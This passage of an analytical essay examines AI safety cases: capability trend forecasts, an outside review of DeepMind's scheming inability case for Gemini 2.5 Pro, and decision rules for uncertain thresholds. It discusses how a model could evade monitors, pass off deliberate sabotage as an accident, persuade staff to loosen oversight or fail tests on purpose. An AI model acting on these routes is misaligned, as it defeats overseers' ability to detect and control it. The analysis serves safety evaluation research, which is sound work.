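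A model three doublings below a danger threshold has a window of 24 months under the November estimate and 14 months under the February estimate. A developer who kept using the November window would have been relying on ten months that the newer data no longer supported.

When AISI tested its February estimate of the doubling time by leaving out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a sensible check of how well the line fits the models already on it, but it can't show whether the next models will follow the same line. AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

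The suite had also become too easy for the two new models, so their estimates have very large upper error bars. The trend argument depends on the measure working as models approach the threshold, which is where a saturated suite fails.

More general measures moved much less. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with Epoch's September 2026 figure of 14 points a year for the trend since 2024. AISI also calculated that the doubling time for METR's software tasks was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The comparison is rough, because one added model can't shift a fitted line very far and Epoch's points aren't doublings. It still counts against the condition that general scores track the dangerous capability. A developer who inferred hacking ability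 from a general index that was roughly on trend would have had no warning that the hacking scores had left their trend.

### An example in doublings

Suppose a model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and the developer treats 40 hours, a working week, as the danger threshold (a hypothetical one). The distance in doublings is

log₂(40 / 12) = 1.74.

The time until a model reaches the threshold is 1.74 times the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the table's last column shows how soon the trend would reach that limit.

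| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 40 hours | Time to reach 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 4 months | AISI's calculation from METR's data, with Mythos Preview | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| 207 days | Roughly METR's longer-run rate since 2019 | 12 months | 12 weeks |

The window can more than double depending on which rate the developer chooses. The slowest rate uses the most data, but much of that data predates the models the developer is trying to predict. A cautious developer would choose 5 months, although AISI's experience suggests that even the fastest rate to date is not a safe limit.

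About three quarters of the distance to the threshold lies above 16 hours, where the developer can't check whether its models still follow the trend. Adding longer tasks to the suite would therefore help more here than fitting a better curve.

The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval in METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol reached 40 hours, so a similar model could already be at the threshold when it is tested.

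### Sudden jumps

A trend argument would fail if dangerous abilities could appear without warning. Lee and colleagues write that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with scale. The opposing view is that many jumps come from how testers score tasks. If a long task counts only when the model completes every step, steady improvement on individual steps looks like a sudden jump. The table shows this for a task with 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, assuming the model can't recover from a mistake.

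| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 73% |

AISI's results fit this pattern fairly well. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose by less than 40%, but someone who looked only at complete attacks would have seen their rate jump from zero to 30%.

An attacker needs the whole attack to work, so a jump from 3% to 52% in the success rate of complete attacks endangers victims even if gradual improvement on the individual steps explains it. For a safety case, it matters whether the developer could have predicted the jump. When an attack depends on many steps that improve together, the developer could have predicted it by measuring performance on the steps and extrapolating.

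Extrapolating from earlier models' scores doesn't work if one missing skill blocks everything else. A model may handle 31 of a task's 32 steps perfectly and always fail the other. When a new version learns that skill, its average success rate across steps hardly changes, but its chance of finishing the task goes from zero to nearly 100%. Testers can look for such bottlenecks by completing the failed step for the model and seeing whether it can do the rest. If it can, the model is only one skill short of the dangerous capability, however low its score.

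A new training method can also change the rate of improvement for many skills at once. AISI starts its trend in late 2024 because reasoning models appeared then, and a trend fitted to earlier years would not have predicted the doubling time that followed. Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute, since AISI's forecast for its Zero Energy range was wrong.

### What a prediction interval should include

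A safety case needs a prediction interval, which describes where the next model may fall. Developers can easily report a confidence interval for the trend instead, which describes only how precisely the data determine the line. The prediction interval is always wider because individual models scatter around the line.

Suppose the developer of the model at 12 hours wants to cover a successor that it will release in three months. With a doubling time of four months, the expected gain is 0.75 doublings. The standard deviations below are invented, and the developer treats the errors as independent and normally distributed.

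| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation after three months, in doublings |
|---|---|
| The pace of the trend | 0.15 |
| The measurement of the current model | 0.4 |
| The scatter of individual models around the trend | 0.5 |

With only the first row, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the successor is about 24 hours, comfortably below 40. With all three, the combined standard deviation is

√(0.15² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.66 doublings,

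and the upper limit is 0.75 + 1.645 × 0.66, or about 1.83 doublings. This corresponds to 43 hours, so the claim fails. The central prediction is the same in both cases, 20 hours.

These figures still assume that the trend continues, but progress could speed up. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, and measures it against both the expected rate and the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Suppose the developer sees a 20% chance of such a speed-up, with doublings taking two months. The chance that the successor exceeds 40 hours is then about 13%, compared with 7% if the trend is certain to continue. Nobody can calculate the 20% from the old data, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

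The best available check on the width of the interval is to test the forecasting method on past models. The developer fits the trend to data up to a past date, predicts the next model's performance, records the error and repeats this for later dates. For AISI's cyber trend, this test would have to include the forecasts that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 proved wrong. As with gains after release, the developer needs 19 past errors to bring the chance that the next one exceeds them all down to 5%, but AISI fits its trends to only a few models.

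Assuming the trend does not change, the upper limit in the example reaches 40 hours after about two and a half months, compared with seven months for the central estimate. Neither figure includes the elicitation gap, which the developer has to subtract from the 1.74 doublings before converting them to months. AISI's larger token budget alone was worth 2.8 doublings, more than the 1.74 available.

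## A published case and its outside review: Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming

The cyber template is for a hypothetical system. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for a real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The danger is scheming, so the model itself is the threat actor. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not intend.

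Six outside reviewers published a review of the case in April 2026. In August a second team, led by the same person, tried to reuse the case for an imaginary robot manufacturer.

### Two abilities that harm requires

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's argument has two premises:

- **Requirement:** To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
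- **Shortfall:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth here means skill at acting covertly and getting around oversight. DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking new information about one's own situation.

Write H for severe harm by scheming, A for stealth and B for situational awareness. The argument is then:

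H → (A and B)

not A, or not B

therefore not H.

This argument is valid whatever A and B stand for. A safe with two locks stays shut to anyone who lacks one of the keys, whichever it is. The argument also holds even if having both abilities isn't enough to cause harm.

An argument from necessary capabilities could save a developer much of the work in the cyber template, which has dozens of risk models to consider. If every route to harm requires one ability, such as stealth, the developer can test for that ability instead of examining each route. But the developer must then show that every route requires it, including routes nobody has thought of. This is the same burden of proof as for side-claim C3.x in the cyber template, that the developer chose the right risk models. A single route that needs no stealth would refute the argument.

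DeepMind cited expert consensus for the claim that harm requires situational awareness. For the claim that harm requires stealth, it compared models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind considered sabotage of the company's code, research and decisions. It expected the case to cover the immediate successors of the tested models for about four months.

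### The tests

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and compared the models' performance with people's. The reviewers thought the tests varied a lot in how much they could show about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the stealth test involves | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|
| Covering up an action from start to finish | Valuable, because it combines several covert skills |
| Getting past an automatic monitor | Informative, because it tests evasion directly |
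| Breaking rules strategically over a long task | Less useful, because a model that plans badly would fail too |
| Working out how oversight operates | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Steering a person's decision without detection | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, and more a test of persuasion than of stealth |

On the last of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. Barrett and colleagues, who ran the August trial, note that models did better than humans on two of the five tasks, probably the two that the reviewers count against DeepMind. Whether the model has "lower performance than humans" overall therefore depends on how someone combines the five results. If top human-level stealth takes all five skills, falling short on three shows that the model lacks it, but those three results are much less reassuring if an attacker can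 get by with persuasion.

DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness and set a pass rate as the threshold. In nine of them, the model had to notice that a setting in its environment stood in the way of its task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests, none of which covers awareness that builds up over several sessions. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

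DeepMind acknowledged some of these weaknesses. It described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that readers should take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt". It also listed defeaters against both premises.

- *Against the requirement:* A model might be so good at coding or hacking that its overseers cannot follow what it does. It might act faster than they can react, or have so many more opportunities than an employee that it needs less stealth. Companies might also watch AI agents less closely than people, because of the volume of work or to save money.
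- *Against the shortfall:* The tests might be too hard, or too specific to say much about sabotage in a real company. Poor elicitation, sandbagging or later improvements in scaffolding could mean that the model is more capable than its scores suggest. The human baselines were few and noisy.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit DeepMind with having already noted ten of them. DeepMind considered its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

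### What the reviewers attacked

The reviewers mainly dispute the requirement, arguing that a company can supply much of the situational awareness a model lacks. The model's instructions may describe where it is working, its memory may carry facts from one session to the next, and its tools may open internal documents. The surrounding software can also supply some stealth by splitting a job into steps that look harmless individually. A model could do harm without hiding anything if it persuaded employees to relax their oversight.

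They also looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 a mistaken software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases one bad change went out through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

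The CrowdStrike incident is a direct counterexample to a claim in DeepMind's diagram, "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

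Both events were also accidents. DeepMind could reply that a scheming model, unlike a careless engineer, needs stealth because scheming is covert by definition. This shows that scheming takes *some* stealth, but the requirement is for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. If a faulty update can get through review when nobody is hiding anything, a schemer may only have to make one deliberate fault look like an ordinary mistake. An average programmer with the same access seems well able to do that.

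A deliberate case would be stronger evidence. The reviewers briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 to a trader who hid his positions. He had to deceive his overseers, so the example supports the view that an insider needs stealth. It counts against DeepMind's argument only if his stealth was below the highest human level, as the reviewers believe.

DeepMind offered thin evidence for the requirement. Its diagram refers to "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that draws the analogy. For the claim of expert consensus, DeepMind cited Cotra (2022) and Ngo and colleagues (2024). The reviewers accept that both works treat situational awareness as important to deliberate deception, but neither establishes how much of it a model needs. Ngo and colleagues also discuss AI failures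 that don't involve situational awareness, such as exploiting flaws in the training reward.

### Logic or premise

The reviewers also object to the "or" in the shortfall. The Declare guidance for CAE discourages disjunctive steps, in which any one of several subclaims is enough to support the parent, because a developer often needs all of them to be confident enough in the parent. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind instead argue that the model lacks both abilities.

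The argument is valid despite this objection. If H requires both A and B, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule out H. The reviewers propose the change because of a different worry, that a model with only one of the abilities could still do harm. That is an objection to the requirement for both abilities, but it affects how much the developer has to show about the model.

| What harm requires | What the developer has to show | What would refute the requirement |
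|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | The model lacks at least one | Harm by a model with only one of them |
| At least one of the abilities | The model lacks both | Harm by a model with neither |
| Neither ability | Tests of these abilities can't rule out harm | – |

If one ability can be enough, the "and" version fixes the case, but then both sets of tests must be right. It doesn't help if harm can happen without either ability, as it did at CrowdStrike. DeepMind's only option would then be to exclude such harm from the claim, so this case would cover only scheming and accidents would need another case.

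The point about the surroundings does expose a gap in the logic. In the requirement, the awareness that matters is that of the whole system, since it makes no difference to the victims whether the model worked out a fact or read it in its instructions. In the shortfall, the awareness is that of the base model, because DeepMind tested little else. Write B(system) and B(model) for the two. The argument then has the premises

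H → B(system)

not B(model)

and nothing follows about H. To close the gap, DeepMind needs a side-claim:

B(system) → B(model),

which means that the system has situational awareness only if the model has it without help. This is probably false for a model whose instructions describe its deployment in detail. The same gap exists for stealth. DeepMind could avoid the side-claim by testing the model together with its tools, memory and instructions, in which case both premises would be about the system.

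The "or" also adds less confidence than it seems to. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that the model lacks top human-level stealth and 70% sure that it lacks basic situational awareness. If the doubts are independent, the reader can be 91% sure that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). But DeepMind supports both subclaims with tests that the model mostly failed, and a model aware enough to recognise a test could fail both sets on purpose. If one error would invalidate both subclaims, the reader can still be only 70% sure.

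The reader then has to multiply either figure by their confidence in the requirement. If that confidence is 60%, the 91% falls to about 55% and the 70% to 42%. Even perfect tests would leave the conclusion at 60%, so DeepMind would gain more from better evidence about what harm requires than from a twelfth test of situational awareness.

### Claims broader than the evidence

The reviewers found that DeepMind's top-level claim covers much more than its argument. According to the diagram, severe harm from "AI model X" is impossible in "deployment Y", even if the model is misaligned. The paper is mostly about harm through scheming, but the claim does not mention scheming, so read literally it also covers a misaligned model that does harm openly or by accident. The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". "X" and "Y" are placeholders, while the evidence concerns particular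 models.

After asking DeepMind what the claim meant, the reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the CrowdStrike example more relevant, because the claim then covers accidents under ordinary oversight. It also means the case depends on safeguards, although an inability claim is supposed to hold without them.

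The deployment is just as unclear. DeepMind limited the case to internal use, but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. A model with access to the software behind those products could do far more damage than one that helps a research team. In the reviewers' analysis, an agent needs only the ability to write and modify code to cause such damage, not stealth or situational awareness. They described a scenario in which an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves its change after the automatic checks pass, and the change causes a cascading failure for companies that rely on Google's cloud.

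Several faults concern the way DeepMind drew the argument:

- *Undefined terms.* Besides severe harm, the reviewers wanted definitions of "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". Without them, nobody can check whether a test measures the right thing.
- *Missing side-claims.* Few of the argument steps come with the conditions that would make them sound, such as a reason to think that the listed abilities don't interact.
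- *Evidence without an argument step.* DeepMind attached evaluation results directly to the claim that the tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming. The results show how models did on the tasks, so the diagram needs a further step to explain why the tasks are representative.

Feakins and colleagues also found the last of these faults in claim C2.2 of the cyber template, which suggests it's an easy mistake to make in this notation. It matters more in DeepMind's case, because the missing step is the one from the test to the capability.

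The reviewers modelled a deployed system as eleven components to show what DeepMind's tests had left out. The components include the language model, the software that assembles its instructions, its memory, the gateway to its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. In the reviewers' view, DeepMind's evaluations test only the language model. Testing the base model makes sense if the aim is to show that it lacks an ability entirely, but a claim about "deployment Y" also has to cover the other ten components.

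### The verdict and DeepMind's position

The reviewers weighed the evidence by comparing likelihoods, as in Good's measure, but gave their verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro or its tests | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model did worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
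| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
| Failing those tasks means lacking basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The weakly supported claims are the ones about deployment. The argument requires only one of the model's two claimed inabilities to be real, but the table gives little reason to be confident in either.

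The reviewers doubt that better tests of the same kind would be enough. Makers of the most safety-critical systems aim for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers argue that no known method can establish such a figure just by observing a system's behaviour from outside. They want developers to add other kinds of evidence, such as proof that nobody changed the model after testing and that somebody has the authority to stop a deployment. These demands would apply to any inability case that relies on tests alone, including a completed cyber template.

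Whether that is the right standard depends on what DeepMind meant the case for. The reviewers judged it as a basis for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests it played some role in the decision. But Google called its approach to misalignment exploratory in the September 2025 version of its safety framework and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the word "exploratory" two months later.

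If the paper was research, we should expect its argument to be incomplete. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing its tests and being unusually explicit about its own defeaters, and they say the gaps reflect the state of the field. But a reader of the model card could easily take the case for more than a research exercise.

Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months. Their only contact with DeepMind was to ask about the top-level claim and to let the company comment on a draft. DeepMind's own list of defeaters already covers some of the criticism, notably about weak oversight and unrepresentative tests, but not the objection that a model's surroundings can supply the abilities it lacks.

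Version 3.1 of DeepMind's safety framework, dated 17 April 2026 on its *Frontier Safety* page, still has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro on its misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. Inconsistency is a weak basis for an inability claim if the model can retry.

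### Reusing the case at a fictional robot company

Most companies that use a frontier model don't build it, so they need to know whether they can rely on the developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues explored this question in 2026 while trying out a method for making decision-makers' understanding explicit, so that others can assess it. For 12 weeks, a team of four played safety experts and managers at "RobotCorp", which makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. In the scenario, the chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and the team considered whether RobotCorp could use DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made part of its own.

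It could not, for three reasons. RobotCorp counts any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable, whereas the reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. DeepMind's case also had unresolved defeaters. Most importantly, DeepMind had assumed its own oversight of the model, which customers who buy access don't get. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the published inability case was "in fact a control case".

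The team then wrote a new case with the claim that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. It divided this allowance among several causes and gave scheming 1 in 40,000. For harm through the robots' software, the case has three branches:

- **Inability:** the agent can't scheme well enough to sabotage the code. This is DeepMind's argument, which the team kept as extra support.
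- **Physical measures:** the robot has hard limits that software can't override, the agent can't change safety-critical settings, and independent monitors watch for abnormal behaviour.
- **Code oversight:** checks find harmful code before it enters the product.

The team now expects to delete the inability branch from any future version. Of the 18 defeaters it lists, 11 concern that branch. Some repeat the review's objections, such as the undefined terms and the reliance on the same kind of test for both abilities. The team also found that it had called DeepMind's argument flawed in one part of its case and relied on it in another.

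A further reason came from the team's search for simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. None of the four it examined in DeepMind's argument passed, including the assumptions that human stealth is a good stand-in for AI stealth and that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees. The team withdrew the oversight assumption because it includes no measurable quantity, so no result could show it to be wrong.

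Even as extra support, a weak branch can do harm, because it lets the other branches look good enough when they aren't. Suppose the agent tries to sabotage a robot, the code checks miss such an attempt 1% of the time, and the physical limits then fail to prevent harm 0.25% of the time. The chance of harm is

0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000,

which only just uses up the allowance. If the team also claimed a 90% chance that the agent is unable to scheme, the target would be met even with checks that miss 10% of attempts. RobotCorp would then be accepting checks ten times worse on the strength of evidence that the reviewers had called weak.

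The code-oversight branch replaces the withdrawn assumption with the testable claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a proportion E of deliberately planted harmful changes without raising too many false alarms. The claim assumes an adversary who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the full review process, but can't alter the systems that check the code. Every change has to match an approved requirement and pass several independent tools. Two people review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation of it, and a further check looks at all the agent's changes together. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and removes its code from every build. If the model version, scaffold or permissions change, RobotCorp runs new tests before the agent can add code again.

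The new branches are better arguments than the old one, but the team has not set a value for E or gathered the evidence for any of the checks. The case also assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to harm from scheming through the robots' software, which leaves nothing for an agent that does damage in other ways, such as through the company's finance systems. Barrett and colleagues present the case as work in progress, and they changed the decision to fit. RobotCorp's head of product development now has to decide whether to keep paying for controls and evidence that might justify deployment later, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

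The trial doesn't independently confirm the review, because Stephen Barrett led both projects and Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the method both teams used, took part in both. But readers can check for themselves the team's finding that DeepMind's argument relies on oversight. Barrett and colleagues think a true inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to companies like RobotCorp. They expect such cases to stop being possible for the most capable models, though, and point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident.

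## What developers do when they cannot establish inability

The team playing RobotCorp responded to a weak inability argument by adding other branches to its case. Developers of leading models have had to do much the same since 2025, because their tests often don't show whether a model has a dangerous capability. When that happens, the developer needs a decision rule that assigns the burden of proof.

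### Two defaults

A developer can treat a model as capable until the developer shows that it isn't, or as incapable until somebody shows that it is. These rules lead to opposite actions when the evidence is unclear and to the same action otherwise.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 followed the first rule. That May, the company explained that models needed stronger protections if they reached capability thresholds, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". A score just under a threshold was therefore not enough to avoid the stronger protections.

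Which default is better depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that releasing a capable model without safeguards (a miss) would cause $980 million of damage, and that putting safeguards on a harmless model (a false alarm) would cost $20 million in blocked work and lost customers. Let p be the probability, after all the tests, that the model is capable. The expected cost is then p × 980 if the developer treats the model as incapable and (1 − p) × 20 if it treats the model as capable. The two are equal at

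p = 20 / (20 + 980) = 2%.

| Result of the tests | p | Expected cost of treating it as incapable | Expected cost of treating it as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability shown | 1% | $9.8 million | $19.8 million |
| Neither shown | 30% | $294 million | $14 million |
| Capability shown | 95% | $931 million | $1 million |

Treating the unresolved model as incapable costs 21 times as much. A 2% limit is also hard to meet. In the earlier example, an argument that deserved 70% confidence left a 6.7% chance that the model could help the data analyst, which is above the limit, so this developer would have to use safeguards.

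If false alarms cost $600 million, perhaps because hospitals lose a tool they need to defend their networks, the break-even point rises to 38% and it becomes cheaper to treat the unresolved model as incapable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch in June 2026, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two months later, Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives but still barred virology and toxicology. If such a change cut the cost of false alarms from $20 million to $3 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.3%.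 More precise safeguards make it sensible to treat more models as capable, provided the safeguards still stop attackers.

The developer usually pays for a false alarm, while other people suffer most of the damage from a miss. A company that expects to pay only 1% of the damage would break even at 67% rather than 2%. Fixing the default in advance, or having a regulator fix it, is therefore safer than letting the company weigh the costs when the model is ready for sale.

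In the example, even a perfect test of the unresolved model would be worth at most $14 million, because that is what the developer expects to lose by using safeguards. If the test would cost more, the developer should use the safeguards and leave the question of inability unresolved.

### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". The worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, described this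 risk as "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic later called applying the protections a "precautionary decision" and explained that it could not confidently rule out such help because of rising test scores.

The burden of proof wasn't the only reason Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company had started preparing them for later models. Using them early gave it practice. It could also remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, whereas nobody can undo an attack or recover stolen weights. In the same announcement, Anthropic made an inability claim by ruling out the need for protections above ASL-3.

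OpenAI also treated models as "High" as a precaution, first in biology in 2025 and then in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its next step concerned Critical, the level above High. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote of its unreleased model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework". A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

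- It can find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Before OpenAI knew whether Astra had a dangerous capability, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and began monitoring its reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. During development, failing to rule out the capability therefore had many of the same consequences as finding it.

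On 1 September, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The threshold's definition requires "many" systems, so the conclusion still involves some extrapolation. But OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in only 25 days, because a few successes can establish a capability.

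In recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic treats its models as having reached one capability threshold but not the next. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means that it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it was not CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the same two judgments, the second "with some uncertainty".

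Under the 2025 wording of Anthropic's policy, the company had to apply the higher standard if it was unsure whether a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so denying that a model has reached a threshold while still unsure doesn't necessarily break its rules. But "we judge that it falls short" is a lower standard of proof than "we have determined that it is sufficiently far below".

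A developer can also change the threshold. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 definition of the novel-weapons threshold considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. thezvi expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Such a change may be sensible in a particular case, but it shifts the burden of proof back to whoever suspects harm.

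### One company, two answers

Another of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the 9 November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company amended the prospectus for its share sale to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole.

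thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks the denial in the card is wrong. The blogger cites an estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, in which 32 of 100 repeated fits gave a factor of 2 or more. If that means a 32% chance of having crossed the threshold, a developer who bears the burden of proof has not met it. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the estimate appears to concern a newer internal model that is close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

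METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

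### The CB-2 denial as a tree

Anthropic doesn't publish its denial of CB-2 as a Claims-Arguments-Evidence diagram. The reconstruction below, for Mythos 5.2, uses the findings that thezvi quotes from the card. They come from an exercise in which people used the model to work on one of two scenarios, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports.

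- **Claim 1:** "Without safeguards, Mythos 5.2 can't give the help that developing a novel chemical or biological weapon requires."
  - **Argument step:** substitution, with side-claim S1.
  - **Claim 2:** "Mythos 5.2 can't functionally replace the rare experts." (This is the denial of CB-2.)
    - **Argument step:** substitution, with side-claims S2 to S6.
    - **Claim 3:** "No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility."
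      - **Evidence:** the graders' scores.
    - **Claim 4:** "The model often misjudges how new an idea is and which technical details matter."
      - **Evidence:** the reports and the graders' comments on them.

In the table, "evidenced" means a published finding supports the side-claim. "Assumed" means the argument depends on it but the quoted findings don't support it, and "absent" means the required value is missing.

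| Side-claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S1. Rare expertise is what limits novel weapons | Assumed | It is part of the definition of CB-2, and thezvi worries about other routes |
| S2. The two scenarios are close enough to weapons work | Assumed | The findings concern only the scenarios |
| S3. A model able to replace an expert would score above a stated level | Absent | thezvi asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold |
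| S4. The participants got nearly all the help that the model could give | Assumed, with evidence against it | Teams reported "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools |
| S5. The model did not underperform on purpose | Partly evidenced, outside the exercise | Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| S6. Better tools will not remove these weaknesses while the claim stands | Assumed | thezvi expects somebody to find a way around them |

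The claims at the bottom have evidence, but most of the side-claims that connect them to weapons don't. S4 is the most pressing because Anthropic itself attributes some of the failures to product surfaces and tool use rather than the model's ability. These may be what METR calls spurious failures.

Other findings from the exercise suggest the model helped a lot. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These findings are consistent with the denial, because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and a model can save an expert two weeks without replacing them. For the same reason, Anthropic could state in June that Mythos 5 without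 safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still deny CB-2.

Despite the criticisms, thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2. The low feasibility scores make that plausible, but without S3 nobody can tell how far short it falls. Anthropic could fill this gap by giving the same scenarios to teams that include a real expert but have no AI. A best score of 3 would be good evidence for the denial if those teams usually scored above 6, but almost no evidence if they also scored 3.

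### Safeguards take over

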